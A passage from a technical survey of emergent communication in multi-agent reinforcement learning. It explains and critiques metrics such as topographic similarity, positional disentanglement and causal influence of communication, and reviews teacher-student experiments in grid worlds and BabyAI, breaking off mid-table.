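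Extra symbols may weaken the structure of a code without changing how often agents succeed. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) varied the number of symbols in a grid-world foraging game. Trained partners succeeded in 97% to 98% of episodes with 4 to 32 symbols. Topographic similarity, a score for how far similar situations get similar messages, stayed between 0.31 and 0.35 for up to 16 symbols and fell to 0.25 with 32, a modest drop given how much the scores varied between runs. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents in a standard speaker-listener game regularly used 30 symbols when 35 were available and 64 when 500 were available, and their shared convention weakened. A different training method kept the vocabulary compact, so having many symbols available does not by itself make agents use many.

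### Two teachers that divide the room differently

Kajić and colleagues also describe teams of two teachers with two symbols each. In their Pong example, one teacher's symbols distinguish "up" from "down" and the other's distinguish "left" from "right", so a symbol from each teacher together identifies one of four areas. The teachers also divided the space along different axes in the other layouts, although they shared only the reward. The researchers call this a basic form of compositional structure.

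Reward explains part of this result, because teachers earn more reward when they divide the room in different ways. A teacher with two symbols can divide the goals into only two groups. If both teachers made the same division, the student would receive only two different messages, and its average walk in the empty room would take at least 6.5 steps instead of 3.5.

However, combining "left or right" with "up or down" earns no more reward than some other codes. Suppose the code has to distinguish four quarters of a room. The quarters can be sorted into two pairs in three ways: left and right, upper and lower, or the two diagonals. Any two of these sortings together identify every quarter, so a teacher that separates left from right works as well with one that separates the diagonals as with one that separates upper from lower. Only one of the three combinations uses both natural axes, so if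 agents picked at random among the perfect codes, about a third of the codes they picked would look neatly spatial. This baseline is rough, because some combinations may be easier for the student's network to learn.

Much simpler agents also learn to divide up the work. Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, simulated two senders with two signals each, a receiver with four possible acts, and four equally likely states. The agents learned by the urn rule, and neither sender saw the other's signal. They approached a perfect code in about three-quarters of the runs, with the two senders dividing the states differently. With eight states and three senders, the agents did so in about a third of the runs.

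The states in these simulations have no positions or other features, so the divisions cannot correspond to real properties. Barrett warns against reading too much into the divisions with a story about Wookiees, who call their states "blue" or "green", "hot" or "cold", and "odd" or "even". Some of them conclude that the world is made of colour, temperature and parity, although another set of divisions would have worked equally well. In the grid world, "left" does correspond to something real, but the fact that two teachers make complementary divisions does not show that they have discovered the room's axes.

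The evidence that the divisions follow those axes is five pairs of maps from selected runs, one pair for each layout. The researchers do not report how many other runs show the same pattern, and they give no compositionality score. The survey *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) identifies topographic similarity and success with new combinations of features as the most common measures of compositionality. The second would not work in this design because each goal cell has its own input. The teacher would have no basis for choosing a symbol for a cell that never held the goal in training, however orderly the rest of its code was.

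Even a perfectly regular version of this code would be compositional only in a weak sense. The student only has to find where two areas overlap, such as the left half and the upper half. *Pyow-Hack*, a paper on ordered signals, calls such a code "trivially compositional" and says there is no strong reason to treat the two signals as one statement with two parts. They could also be two independent statements by two senders. A sequence such as "left, then up" would differ from this code if reversing the symbols changed the route, but in the two-teacher code each symbol belongs to its own teacher.

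It also matters whether the student understands the symbols separately. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes a test with two senders, one signaling "dress" or "suit" and the other "red" or "blue". The second sender then replaces "red" with an unfamiliar signal. A receiver that understood the parts would still know that "dress" means a dress, but the standard urn-learning receiver no longer does, because it has learned each pair of signals as a single unit. On average it loses one bit of information, twice as much as a receiver that understands the parts.

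The same test would suit the Pong code, but Kajić and colleagues did not run it. If an unfamiliar symbol replaced "up", a student that understood "left" separately would still go left. The student's network has a separate input for each symbol, so it could in principle learn their meanings separately.

### Scrambling one teacher's symbol

The researchers ran a related test on teams of five teachers. Each teacher had two symbols, so a team had 2⁵ = 32 possible messages. For each teacher in turn, they ran 1,000 episodes in which they replaced that teacher's symbol with a random one from its vocabulary. Performance fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the teacher. They concluded that every teacher mattered, but some more than others.

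The largest of these drops does not fit the procedure as described. A random choice between two symbols picks the original half the time, and in those episodes nothing changes, so the average reward should fall by no more than about 50%, even if the other symbol always leads to failure. Larger drops would be possible if the replacement was always the other symbol or changed at every step.

The difference in importance between teachers is more convincing than the exact percentages. The researchers sorted each team's five results from largest to smallest before averaging across teams, which would produce a gradual decline even if the teachers were equally important. But with 1,000 episodes per teacher, chance would separate equally important teachers by only a few percentage points, far less than the reported range.

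The researchers looked at a few teams with especially large drops and found one dominant teacher that used a different symbol for each half of the layout. They suspected an artefact of training. The student's lack of memory could explain why this teacher matters so much. A wrong symbol from it sends the student to the wrong half, and the student may never come back. A wrong symbol from a teacher that only distinguishes neighbouring routes may add just a step or two. The first division of the room is also the most valuable. In the empty room, it can cut the average walk from 12.5 steps to 6.5, so it may be the easiest for the agents to discover through reward.

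The unequal drops are also some evidence that the symbols served separate functions. If the team had assigned the 32 messages to goals at random, changing any one symbol would usually send the student to an unrelated place, and all five teachers would matter about equally. The test does not show what those functions were, or whether they matched directions such as "left" and "up".

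## Measuring how messages relate to task variables

Kajić and colleagues interpreted their codes by looking at coloured maps. This works for a few selected runs, but nobody can compare thousands of codes that way, and an observer looking for "left" and "up" will tend to find them. Researchers therefore also score codes with formulas. These formulas measure different properties of a code, so their scores can conflict even on a very small example.

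Four equally likely goals have coordinates *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. The teacher sends two symbols, each also 0 or 1. In code A, it sends *x* and then *y*. In code B, it sends *x* XOR *y* (1 if the coordinates differ, 0 if they are equal) and then *y*.

| Goal (*x*, *y*) | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 0, 1 | 01 | 11 |
| 1, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 01 |

Both codes give every goal its own message, so a student that has learned either one can always find the goal and earns the same reward.

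### How much information a message carries

The entropy of the messages, *H*(*m*) = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*), is 2 bits in both codes because the four messages are equally common. Entropy measures only variety, and a teacher that picked its symbols at random would also score 2 bits. Mutual information, the basis of Eccles and colleagues' signalling bonus, can also be written, for a task variable *v*, as

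*I*(*m*; *v*) = Σ *p*(*m*, *v*) log₂ [*p*(*m*, *v*) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*v*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of messages and values. In both codes, the whole message carries 2 bits about the goal and 1 bit about each coordinate. Any list of four different names would do the same. This measure can therefore show that the information is there, but not how the code arranges it.

The codes differ only when we look at single symbols. In code A, the first symbol carries 1 bit about *x* and none about *y*. In code B, the first symbol carries no information about either coordinate alone. If the first symbol is 1, the goal is (0, 1) or (1, 0), so *x* and *y* could each still be 0 or 1.

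In an experiment, the probabilities come from counting episodes, and small counts make mutual information look too high. If every message occurred only once, each would appear to predict everything about its episode. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studies language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. Zhang and Emu shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation to see how much apparent information arises by chance.

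Another method is to train a classifier to predict the task variable from the message and test it on messages it has not seen. Its accuracy means little without a baseline. In the task with the aircraft and the ground vehicle, Chauhan and Bera trained a decoder to predict which of four sectors held the goal from the aircraft's symbol. It was right 53.5% of the time, well above the 25% expected from random guessing but only 9 points above the 44.5% expected from always naming the most common sector. The pair still almost always reached the goal, probably because the aircraft sends a new symbol at every decision, so no single symbol has to identify the sector.

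The result also depends on what the classifier can learn. A linear classifier adds up the symbols with weights and compares the total with a threshold. It can recover *x* from code A without error, but it gets at most three of the four messages right in code B. A lookup table gets all four right in both codes. A flexible classifier therefore tests whether the information is present. A simple classifier can fail even when the information is present, because it detects only information that is easy to read.

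### Topographic similarity

Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed topographic similarity in 2006, and it has become the standard score for structure. For every pair of situations *i* and *j*, the researcher calculates the distance between the situations, *d*ₛ, and the distance between their messages, *d*ₘ. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

topographic similarity = Spearman({*d*ₛ(*i*, *j*)}, {*d*ₘ(*i*, *j*)}), over all pairs *i* < *j*.

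According to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), researchers usually compare discrete messages by counting the symbols that differ or the edits needed to turn one message into the other. For continuous messages, they often use straight-line distance.

The four goals form six pairs, of which four differ in one coordinate and two, the opposite corners, differ in both. Code A reproduces these distances exactly and scores 1. In code B, messages for opposite corners differ in only one symbol, while the neighbouring goals (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the messages 00 and 11, which differ in both. The goal distances and code B's message distances each contain four 1s and two 2s, but no pair has a 2 in both lists. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to −2/3 and the squared deviations in each list sum to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5.

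A perfect score is weak evidence of structure on such a small task. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four goals, of which 8 get the perfect score of 1 and the other 16 score −0.5. A teacher that picked an assignment at random would therefore get a perfect score a third of the time.

On larger tasks, the score can be too low. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020) constructs a miniature language in which every symbol belongs to one attribute. The language scores only 0.82 because one attribute takes two symbols and the other takes one. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing the learned code's score by the score of a perfect code on the same objects.

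*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) raises the further objection that synonyms and free word order lower the score, although human languages have both and are still compositional. In an open room, "up, right" and "right, up" lead to the same cell, so a teacher that used both would score lower for harmless variation. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) therefore reports separate entropy-based scores for synonyms, words with several meanings and freedom of word order.

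Chaabouni and colleagues found that topographic similarity fell as the number of possible messages grew. They regard this as a flaw, because a good measure should describe the code independently of its channel. This effect may partly explain the lower score that *From Grunts to Lexicons* reported with 32 symbols.

### Whether each symbol has its own meaning

Topographic similarity treats messages as wholes. Chaabouni and colleagues introduced positional disentanglement to test whether each position in a message describes a single attribute. For position *j*, let *s*ⱼ be the symbol there, let *a*₁ be the attribute about which it carries the most information, and let *a*₂ be the runner-up. With *L* positions, the score is

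posdis = (1/*L*) Σⱼ [*I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₁) − *I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₂)] / *H*(*s*ⱼ).

In code A, each position carries 1 bit about one coordinate and none about the other, so both positions score 1 and the code's average is 1. In code B, the second position also scores 1, but the first scores 0 because it carries no information about either coordinate, so the code's average is 0.5.

This score does not measure whether a message is complete. A teacher that sent *x* twice would score 1, although the student would never learn *y*. Chaabouni and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only agents that have solved the task.

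The same researchers also offer a score for codes in which order does not matter, called bag-of-symbols disentanglement. It uses the number of times each symbol occurs in the message instead of the symbol in each position. This score reverses the ranking of our two codes. In code A, the number of 1s is *x* + *y*, which is equally informative about both coordinates, so the score is 0. In code B, the number of 1s is one when *x* = 1 and zero or two when *x* = 0. The count therefore carries 1 bit about *x* and half a bit about *y*. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the score is (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 1/3.

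Code A fails only because it uses the same two symbols for both coordinates. If it used "left" and "right" for *x* and "down" and "up" for *y*, it would score 1 on this measure as well.

The metrics also disagree in practice. Across all the successful runs of Chaabouni and colleagues, topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols score. A single "compositionality" score therefore reflects the kind of compositionality that the chosen metric measures. These correlations don't show whether codes with high scores work better for new goals.

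*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) adds a measure that starts from the meanings instead of the symbols. For each fact, the measure finds the symbol that leaves the least uncertainty about that fact, then subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from 1. In its plain form, it gives 1 for code A and 0.5 for code B. Unlike positional disentanglement, it would penalise a teacher that sent *x* twice, since no symbol would reveal *y*.

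*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) allows one symbol to express two attributes at once, as a verb ending can express both person and number. It computes topographic similarity with each pair of attributes fused into one, then takes the highest value. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searches for the smallest meaningful pieces of messages. In the codes it examined, most pieces had about one meaning each, which suggests some compositionality, but this showed no obvious correlation with topographic similarity.

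### A dictionary of places

The scores so far describe a whole code with one number. To find out what a particular symbol means, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, used normalised pointwise mutual information, a measure that linguists use to find words that belong together. For a message or part of a message *g* and a feature of the situation *c*, it is

NPMI(*g*; *c*) = log₂ [*p*(*g*, *c*) / (*p*(*g*) *p*(*c*))] / −log₂ *p*(*g*, *c*).

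The value is 1 if *g* and *c* always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. In code A, "1 in first position" and "*x* = 1" each have probability 1/2 and always coincide, so the score is log₂ 2 / log₂ 2 = 1. In code B, they coincide in one case out of four, as unrelated events would, so the score is 0. But if *g* is a whole message and *c* is a goal, every correct pair scores 1 in both codes. The measure can therefore find both regular parts and plain names, depending on which pieces of the message the researcher tests.

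Lipinski and colleagues applied it to a game about relative position. The sender sees five numbers in a row, with the target number blanked out, and sends three symbols from an alphabet of 26. The receiver sees a longer row that contains these five numbers and picks the target from a few candidates. Since the sender sees neither the target nor its place in the longer row, it has to describe the target by its neighbours, as in "two to the right of 18". All 16 trained pairs were more than 98% accurate.

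Over 90% of the pairs had special messages for targets at or next to the ends of the row, such as 11, 11, 11 for the beginning. About a quarter of the pairs also had messages made of parts. In one pair, a 7 in first position meant "two to the right of" and the 0, 2 that followed meant "18".

The researchers tested these translations by composing new messages from the dictionary and sending them to the receiver. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

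| Messages composed from the dictionary | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for the ends of the row | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| The part for a number, without its position | 22% | 28% |
| The parts for a number and its position | 30% | 78% |

The 78% figure in the paper's summary is the best case. On average, adding the part for position raised accuracy by only 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds for entering a translation in the dictionary to maximise this accuracy. They suspect that the meaning of many parts depends on context, which a table of pairs cannot capture. The dictionary is convincing for the ends of the row, but for the composed messages it works well only in some pairs.

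### Scores for continuous messages

When a message is a list of real numbers, no two messages may be identical, so counting them is of little use. Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language*, instead sort the messages into groups, for example by the position of the goal, and ask how much of their spread lies between the groups. Let group *i* contain *M*ᵢ messages with mean m̄ᵢ, and let m̄ be the mean of all messages. Then

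between = Σᵢ *M*ᵢ ‖m̄ᵢ − m̄‖²,

within = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖*m*ᵢⱼ − m̄ᵢ‖²,

β = between / (within + between).

A β close to 1 means that messages in the same group lie close together and the groups lie far apart. In the two example codes, each message can be treated as a point at a corner of a square. Grouping code A by *x* gives β = 0.5, because half of the spread comes from *x* and half from *y*. In code B, the messages for *x* = 0 are at two opposite corners and those for *x* = 1 are at the other two. Both groups have their mean at the centre of the square, so β is 0, although the message reveals *x* completely. β measures only differences between group means. It also ignores which groups are neighbours, so it does not show whether neighbouring goals have neighbouring messages.

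A second problem is that β is above zero even for random groups. If *M* messages are sorted at random into *N* groups, β averages (*N* − 1)/(*M* − 1), which is already 1/3 for four messages in two groups. The F-test takes the number of messages and groups into account:

*F* = [between/(*N* − 1)] / [within/(*M* − *N*)].

If *F* exceeds a critical value, the group means differ by more than chance would normally produce. For code A grouped by *x*, *F* is 2 and the critical value at the usual 5% level is 18.5, so four messages are too few to establish even a perfect pattern. With hundreds of messages, even a weak pattern passes the test. For a given number of messages and groups, *F* depends only on β, so a large *F* adds no evidence of a strong relationship beyond β itself. The standard critical values also assume single measurements with normally distributed scatter, and messages made of several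 numbers may not meet these assumptions.

Entropy and topographic similarity also need some adjustment. To calculate entropy, Wieczorek and colleagues reduce the messages to the two dimensions in which they vary most, divide the plane into a grid of squares and count the messages in each. The result depends on the size of the squares. Large squares merge different messages, while squares small enough to hold only one message each give all codes the same entropy.

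For topographic similarity, they report the slope of a line fitted to the distances instead of a correlation. Doubling every number in every message doubles the slope but does not change the correlation, so slopes can be compared only between codes whose messages are on the same scale.

### The choice of what counts as meaning

Topographic similarity requires a distance between situations, and the other scores require a list of attributes or groups. The researcher chooses these, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose a wall separates the goals (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that the only path between them runs past the other two goals and is three times as long. With the same messages, code A still scores 1 if we measure the distance between goals by coordinates, but only 0.45 if we measure it by walking distance.

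The ranking of the two codes reverses if we describe each goal by whether its coordinates differ and by *y*. Code B then scores 1 on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, and code A scores −0.5 and 0.5. Columns and rows are still the more natural choice in a grid world, because moving left or right changes only *x*, but the formulas do not take into account how the student moves.

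Other choices are just as reasonable. Two goals on either side of the student are only two cells apart but require opposite first moves, so their messages should be similar if the code describes places, but not if it describes next moves. Distance between Q-matrices combines the effects of walls, goals and actions. Wieczorek and colleagues use the Euclidean distance over all entries, which also counts cells that the student never enters, alongside a weighted sum of the distances between the goals and between the walls. In *From Grunts to Lexicons*, the "meaning" consists of both the positions and the scores of the items, so a code that described only the scores could not reach 1, however regular it was.

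Wieczorek and colleagues compressed Q-matrices from small mazes into messages of five numbers, without any feedback from the student. For the 210 tasks with one wall cell, β was 0.875 when they grouped the messages by wall position and 0.133 when they grouped the same messages by goal position. Random groups of this size would average 0.067. The F-value for goals was 2.14, above the critical value of 1.74, so the goal had a statistically significant but weak effect on the messages. Testing only goals could therefore produce a significant result without revealing that the messages mainly encoded wall position.

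### Information that is present and information that is used

A message can contain information that the student ignores. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give broad definitions of positive signalling and positive listening, the two behaviours that Eccles and colleagues rewarded. An agent is signalling if its messages depend statistically on anything it observes or does, and listening if some message changes its behaviour compared with a blank message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this kind of listening "a relatively weak demand", since any change in behaviour satisfies it. All the scores described so far measure signalling, except for the test in which Lipinski and colleagues sent composed messages to the receiver.

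Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents can signal even when their messages reach no listener. In their games, two agents see a table of payoffs that changes every round, exchange symbols and then act simultaneously. The researchers measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions per agent, it averaged 0.202, far more than random messages would give, and one agent seemed to be announcing its plans. The researchers then trained other agents whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery. The score was still 0.198, although no agent could have learned anything from the real messages.

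The apparent code arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Training organized these layers around the choice of action, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. With separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028. The messages were of little use to the agents, because both saw the payoffs and could predict each other's actions about as well without them.

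In the simplest grid worlds, only the teacher sees the goal, so if the student finds it faster than any student could without messages, the messages must be having an effect. When agents have other sources of information, success is much weaker evidence that the messages matter. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), pairs of simulated robots evolved to find food. In one run, a robot signalled during 96% of its time on the food and only 1.3% of its time elsewhere, which is a very clear code. In another run the robots did not signal at all, yet the two runs did not differ significantly in performance. When the robots had a compass, signalling died out.

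To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The researcher keeps the student's situation fixed, substitutes different messages and records how the action probabilities change. Let π(*a* | *p*, *m*) be the student's policy in cell *p*, as before, and let *w*(*m*) be the weight of each message, with the weights adding up to 1. The average policy is π̄(*a* | *p*) = Σₘ *w*(*m*) π(*a* | *p*, *m*), and

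CIC(*p*) = Σₘ Σₐ *w*(*m*) π(*a* | *p*, *m*) log₂ [π(*a* | *p*, *m*) / π̄(*a* | *p*)].

The result is averaged over situations. If the student ignores the messages, every fraction equals 1 and the score is 0. Suppose the four goals are the corners of a room and the student starts in the centre. It first walks left or right to the goal's column, and then up or down. Two messages lead to "left" and two to "right", so with equal weights the score for the first move is 1 bit. The message carries 2 bits, but the information about *y* has no effect until later. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that their version covers only the next action and suggest measuring the effect over several steps.

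The weights can also make the score misleading. Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the probability that the sender sends it in the current situation. A well-trained teacher may always send the same message for a given goal, so that message gets all the weight. The average policy is then the student's response to that message, so the score is 0 even if the student follows every message perfectly. For such a teacher, the weights should reflect how often each message occurs across all goals.

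The published scores also need careful interpretation. In the table by Lowe and colleagues, the lowest possible score for four symbols is 1.386, not 0. That value is the natural logarithm of 4, which suggests that their calculation added a constant. The average score was 1.408, so only about 0.02 of it reflects any influence.

Blanking out the channel after training is a less reliable test, since a neural network may fail simply because it has never met an empty message. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate pair without a channel for comparison. Zhang and Emu use both a blank message and a real one from a different problem. In one test with arithmetic problems, messages about a different problem lowered their language models' accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and having the right content instead raised it by 5.17. These effects nearly cancelled, so accuracy was only 1 point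 lower with messages than without. On harder mathematics problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but 8.33 of these remained when the message was about a different problem. In a maze, the equivalent test is to give the student a message meant for another goal.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) swaps symbols while keeping the receiver's situation fixed, and notes that the resulting change in behaviour does not show that the symbol has a meaning people can understand. However, changing one symbol at a time can reveal a role that the statistical scores miss. In code B, the first symbol carries no information about *x* or *y* and scores 0 for positional disentanglement, but changing only that symbol always sends the student to the other column in the same row. Changing only the second symbol, which scores 1, sends the student to the opposite corner.

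## A message at every step: telling the student what to do next

Kajić and colleagues' teacher has to convey a whole route in one symbol. A teacher that can send a new message before every move has an easier task, because each message only has to cover the next move, such as "turn left". Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, trained such a teacher, learned what its messages meant, and then used them to guide the student themselves.

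### Nine messages in BabyAI

The experiments use BabyAI, a platform of 19 grid-world levels of increasing difficulty. The agent receives an instruction in simple English, such as "put the green box next to the green ball", and sees a square of seven by seven cells ahead of it. Its seven actions include turning, stepping forward and handling objects. To reach a cell on its left, it has to turn left and then step forward. Mul and colleagues used six levels. GoToObj, the simplest, is a six-by-six room with a single object to reach. GoToLocal adds distracting objects, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal require the agent to pick up or move objects, and the other two levels are mazes of nine rooms.

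Training had three stages:

1. An expert agent learned each level from reward, and the researchers recorded what it did.
2. The teacher (the paper's "Guide") learned to predict the expert's action at every step of these recordings. A baseline student (the "Learner") separately learned to do the same.
3. A new student learned from the recordings while receiving a message from the trained teacher at every step. The teacher's network kept adjusting too.

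The teacher and student have almost the same network. It combines the instruction with the current view, passes the result through a memory, and ends in a policy module that picks the action. The teacher's network also has a bottleneck between the memory and the policy module. The bottleneck turns the memory's output into two tokens, each one of three possible words, which allows nine messages. The teacher's policy module receives only the message. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax method lets gradients pass through the tokens. In the third stage, the teacher's policy module is no longer used, and the messages go to the student's policy module, which also receives information from the student's own view and memory.

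Unlike the sender in Lewis's game, the teacher gets the same information as the student, here the same instruction and the same view, so its only advantage is that it has already been trained. Mul and colleagues therefore expected messages to speed up the student's learning but not to raise its final success rate. The messages did speed up learning on all six levels, in three runs each. This is not very surprising, because a guided student can do well as soon as it has learned which action goes with each of nine messages, while the baseline student has to learn the whole task.

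The researchers also trained teachers on one level and paired them with new students on another. On PickupLoc, teachers from two other levels helped almost as much as a teacher trained on PickupLoc. On PutNextLocal, the teacher trained on that level was clearly the best. A teacher from PickupLoc still sped up learning, though less than letting the student practise on PickupLoc first. A teacher trained on three levels at once was as useful on each of them as a teacher trained on that level alone.

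Mul and colleagues conclude that the messages convey skills that apply across levels. A simpler explanation is that the messages encode actions. A left turn is the same action on every level, so the code stays valid wherever the teacher still knows which action is right. The teacher also kept learning at the new level, so the results do not show how useful its old code would have been unchanged.

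### How much of the link to actions the design builds in

The trained teacher's messages correlated strongly with its actions. On PutNextLocal, for example, the teacher took the same action every time it produced a particular message.

The training method makes this almost inevitable. Let *a*\* be the expert's action, *m* the message, and *q*(*a* | *m*) the probability that the teacher's policy module gives to action *a*. The second stage minimises the average of −log *q*(*a*\* | *m*). For any given code, the policy module does best by matching the frequencies in the recordings, and the average loss is then the entropy *H*(*a*\* | *m*). The mutual information between messages and expert actions is

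*I*(*m*; *a*\*) = *H*(*a*\*) − *H*(*a*\* | *m*).

The recordings fix *H*(*a*\*), so a lower loss means higher mutual information. The second stage therefore trains the messages to predict the next action, and nine messages are enough to give each of the seven actions its own. Since the agents always execute the most probable action, each message can lead the teacher to only one action. The correlation confirms that training worked, but it is not evidence that agents would communicate next moves if the design left them free to choose.

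Mul and colleagues also sorted the teacher's views by where the target was. On GoToObj, the teacher clearly favoured one message when the target was ahead, another when it was on the left and a third when it was on the right. This does not show that the messages also encode the target's direction, because an expert with the target on its left will usually turn left. When the target was out of sight, the teacher used a wider spread of messages. That fits a code for actions better than a code for the target's direction, because an agent that cannot see the target still has to choose between turning and stepping forward.

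The student can ignore the messages, since its policy module also has other information. To check whether it used them, the researchers calculated the causal influence of communication, which measures how strongly a message changes the next action. This influence tended to fall during training on five of the six levels. On the other, GoToObj, it rose, and the trend turned downward only when they included more training after the student had stopped improving.

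They interpret the fall as growing independence. But their score, like Lowe and colleagues' original, can also fall just because the teacher becomes more certain of what to send.

*Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang and colleagues, 2019) tested independence more directly. The set-up was the same, except that the student could request messages for a small penalty, and during validation the researchers forced the messages on or off. Early on, when the student requested a message at every step, its accuracy with messages rose steeply, while its accuracy without them barely changed. Its accuracy without messages caught up only after it had started to request fewer. This student seems to have become independent by practising without help, which Mul and colleagues' student never had to do. In many runs it ended up more accurate without messages than with them, perhaps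 because by then it rarely received any.

Kolb and colleagues also found that three of the nine messages accounted for most of the communication. A code for actions needs only three messages on a level where the agent just has to turn left, turn right and step forward.

### Sending the student messages by hand

A correlation between messages and actions doesn't show that the student follows the messages, because the student may see the same wall as the teacher and reach the same decision. Mul and colleagues therefore replaced the teacher's messages with their own. They took the student from the point in training where causal influence was highest, listed the action that usually went with each message, and used the list as a dictionary.

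The researchers first used messages to make the student perform two "dances". For the "pirouette", they sent one message four times, and the student turned on the spot. For the "waltz", they repeated a group of three messages four times, and the student walked in a larger loop. They then sent 500 random messages, each closely tied to one action. The student took the expected action in 76% of cases on GoToObj and 72% on GoToLocal.

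The researchers don't report how often a student that ignored the messages would match them. If the messages asked for "left", "right" and "forward" equally often, such a student would match them a third of the time, whatever moves it made. Suppose the message decides the move in a share *s* of cases and makes no difference in the rest. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/3 = 0.76 on GoToObj, so *s* is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.58 on GoToLocal. The messages thus had a large effect, though smaller than the raw percentages suggest. With 500 messages per level, the difference between the two levels could easily be due to chance.

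Obedience fell short of 100% because the student also uses its own view. In training, the message and the view nearly always pointed to the same action, but with random messages they can conflict. If the message means "forward" but the student is facing a wall or the target is right beside it, the student does not always follow the message. A perfect score would be a bad sign, since it would mean that the student ignored its surroundings. Some of the shortfall may also come from the dictionary, which records only the most common action for each message.

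This is the strongest evidence in the study that the code is interpretable, because the researchers chose messages themselves and predicted what the student would do in response. It does not show that the code is structured, because Mul and colleagues did not test whether either of the two tokens in a message has a meaning of its own. A lookup table with nine entries would explain all their results. In later work, they hope to "break the strong correlation between messages and actions" and encourage more general guidance.

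### Commands without a bottleneck

Messages can become commands even when the teacher's own actions do not depend on them. In *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (Barde, Karch and colleagues, 2021), the teacher (the "architect") cannot act. The student (the "builder") moves around a five-by-six grid and can pick up and place blocks. Both see the whole grid, but only the teacher knows what to build, and the student never receives a reward.

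The agents take turns to learn. The teacher first sends random messages, watches what the student does, and trains a model of its reactions. It then uses the model to plan, choosing at each step the message most likely to lead to the goal. The student then learns to imitate its own behaviour in these guided episodes. If a message happened to produce a useful action in some situation, the teacher sends it often in that situation, and imitation makes the response more reliable. The student's network is trained from scratch each time, so it forgets its responses to messages that the teacher no longer uses.

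With 18 messages, the pairs succeeded in more than 80% of episodes when placing a block and when arranging blocks in a line. In the placing task, the student's actions at first depended more on the state of the grid than on the messages, but after about 25 rounds they depended more on the messages. Pairs trained only to place blocks also solved the other tasks more than 85% of the time without retraining. We should expect this transfer, like the transfer between BabyAI levels, from a code for single actions, because every task can reuse it.

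Barde and colleagues describe the code as low-level and note that the student still depends on it at the end of training. Here too, the set-up favours commands. The student has no memory, so a message can directly affect only its next action, and its only information about the goal comes from the messages. The researchers suggest penalising the teacher for each message to see whether broader meanings emerge.

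### Longer intervals between messages

In *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, Unger and Bruni (2020) changed the timing directly by having the teacher (the "sender") send a new message every *n* steps, with *n* ranging from 1 to 64. They returned to BabyAI but dropped both imitation and the straight-through method, which they consider unrealistic. They hypothesized that ordinary deep reinforcement learning is enough for a code to emerge if the environment gives the agents a reason to communicate. To create that reason, they let the teacher see the map but limited the student (the "receiver") to seeing two cells. The teacher can choose from 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible messages.

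The agents learned to communicate without the straight-through method, and in some cases they adapted to a new environment faster than a single agent doing the whole task. When the teacher sent a message at every step, the messages indicated the next action, as in Mul and colleagues' experiment. Unlike theirs, this experiment had no imitation bottleneck pushing the messages towards actions, so the shared result suggests that frequent messaging by itself favours commands.

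With 64 steps between messages, telling the student only its next move would be of little use. The messages came to stand for strategies instead, such as following a wall, and the student used its own view of two cells to work out the individual moves. Unger and Bruni conclude that longer intervals encourage more abstract meanings.

The teacher could not just send a longer list of moves, because the number of possible lists soon exceeds the number of messages. If each move is a left turn, a right turn or a step forward, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, sequences of 15 moves, and 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, sequences of 16, so even 16.8 million messages are too few to specify every route of 16 moves, let alone 64. Most of these routes are pointless, so a teacher could manage with a list of useful ones, but a rule that the student applies for itself covers many routes at once.

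A message like this is also harder to decode. "Follow the wall" leads to a turn in one cell and a step forward in another, so a table that pairs each message with the next action may show only a weak correlation. An observer has to look at longer stretches of the walk and at what the student could see during them.

### "Goal is close in front of you"

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) looks at the same questions outside grid worlds. The student (the "navigator") moves through 3D scans of real buildings in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees. It has a camera with depth vision and must find coloured cylinders in a given order. The teacher (the "oracle") has a map showing the walls, the cylinders and the student, but does not know which colour comes next. At every step, the agents exchange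 two rounds of messages before the student moves.

The researchers compared two channels. In the "unstructured" one, a message is two unrestricted numbers. In the "structured" one, it is a pair of weights on two learned "words", and the weights add up to 1. Neither channel is truly discrete. They also tried discrete symbols with Gumbel-softmax, but the agents failed to learn.

| | One goal: share found | Three goals: share found | Three goals: share found, adjusted for detours |
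|---|---|---|---|
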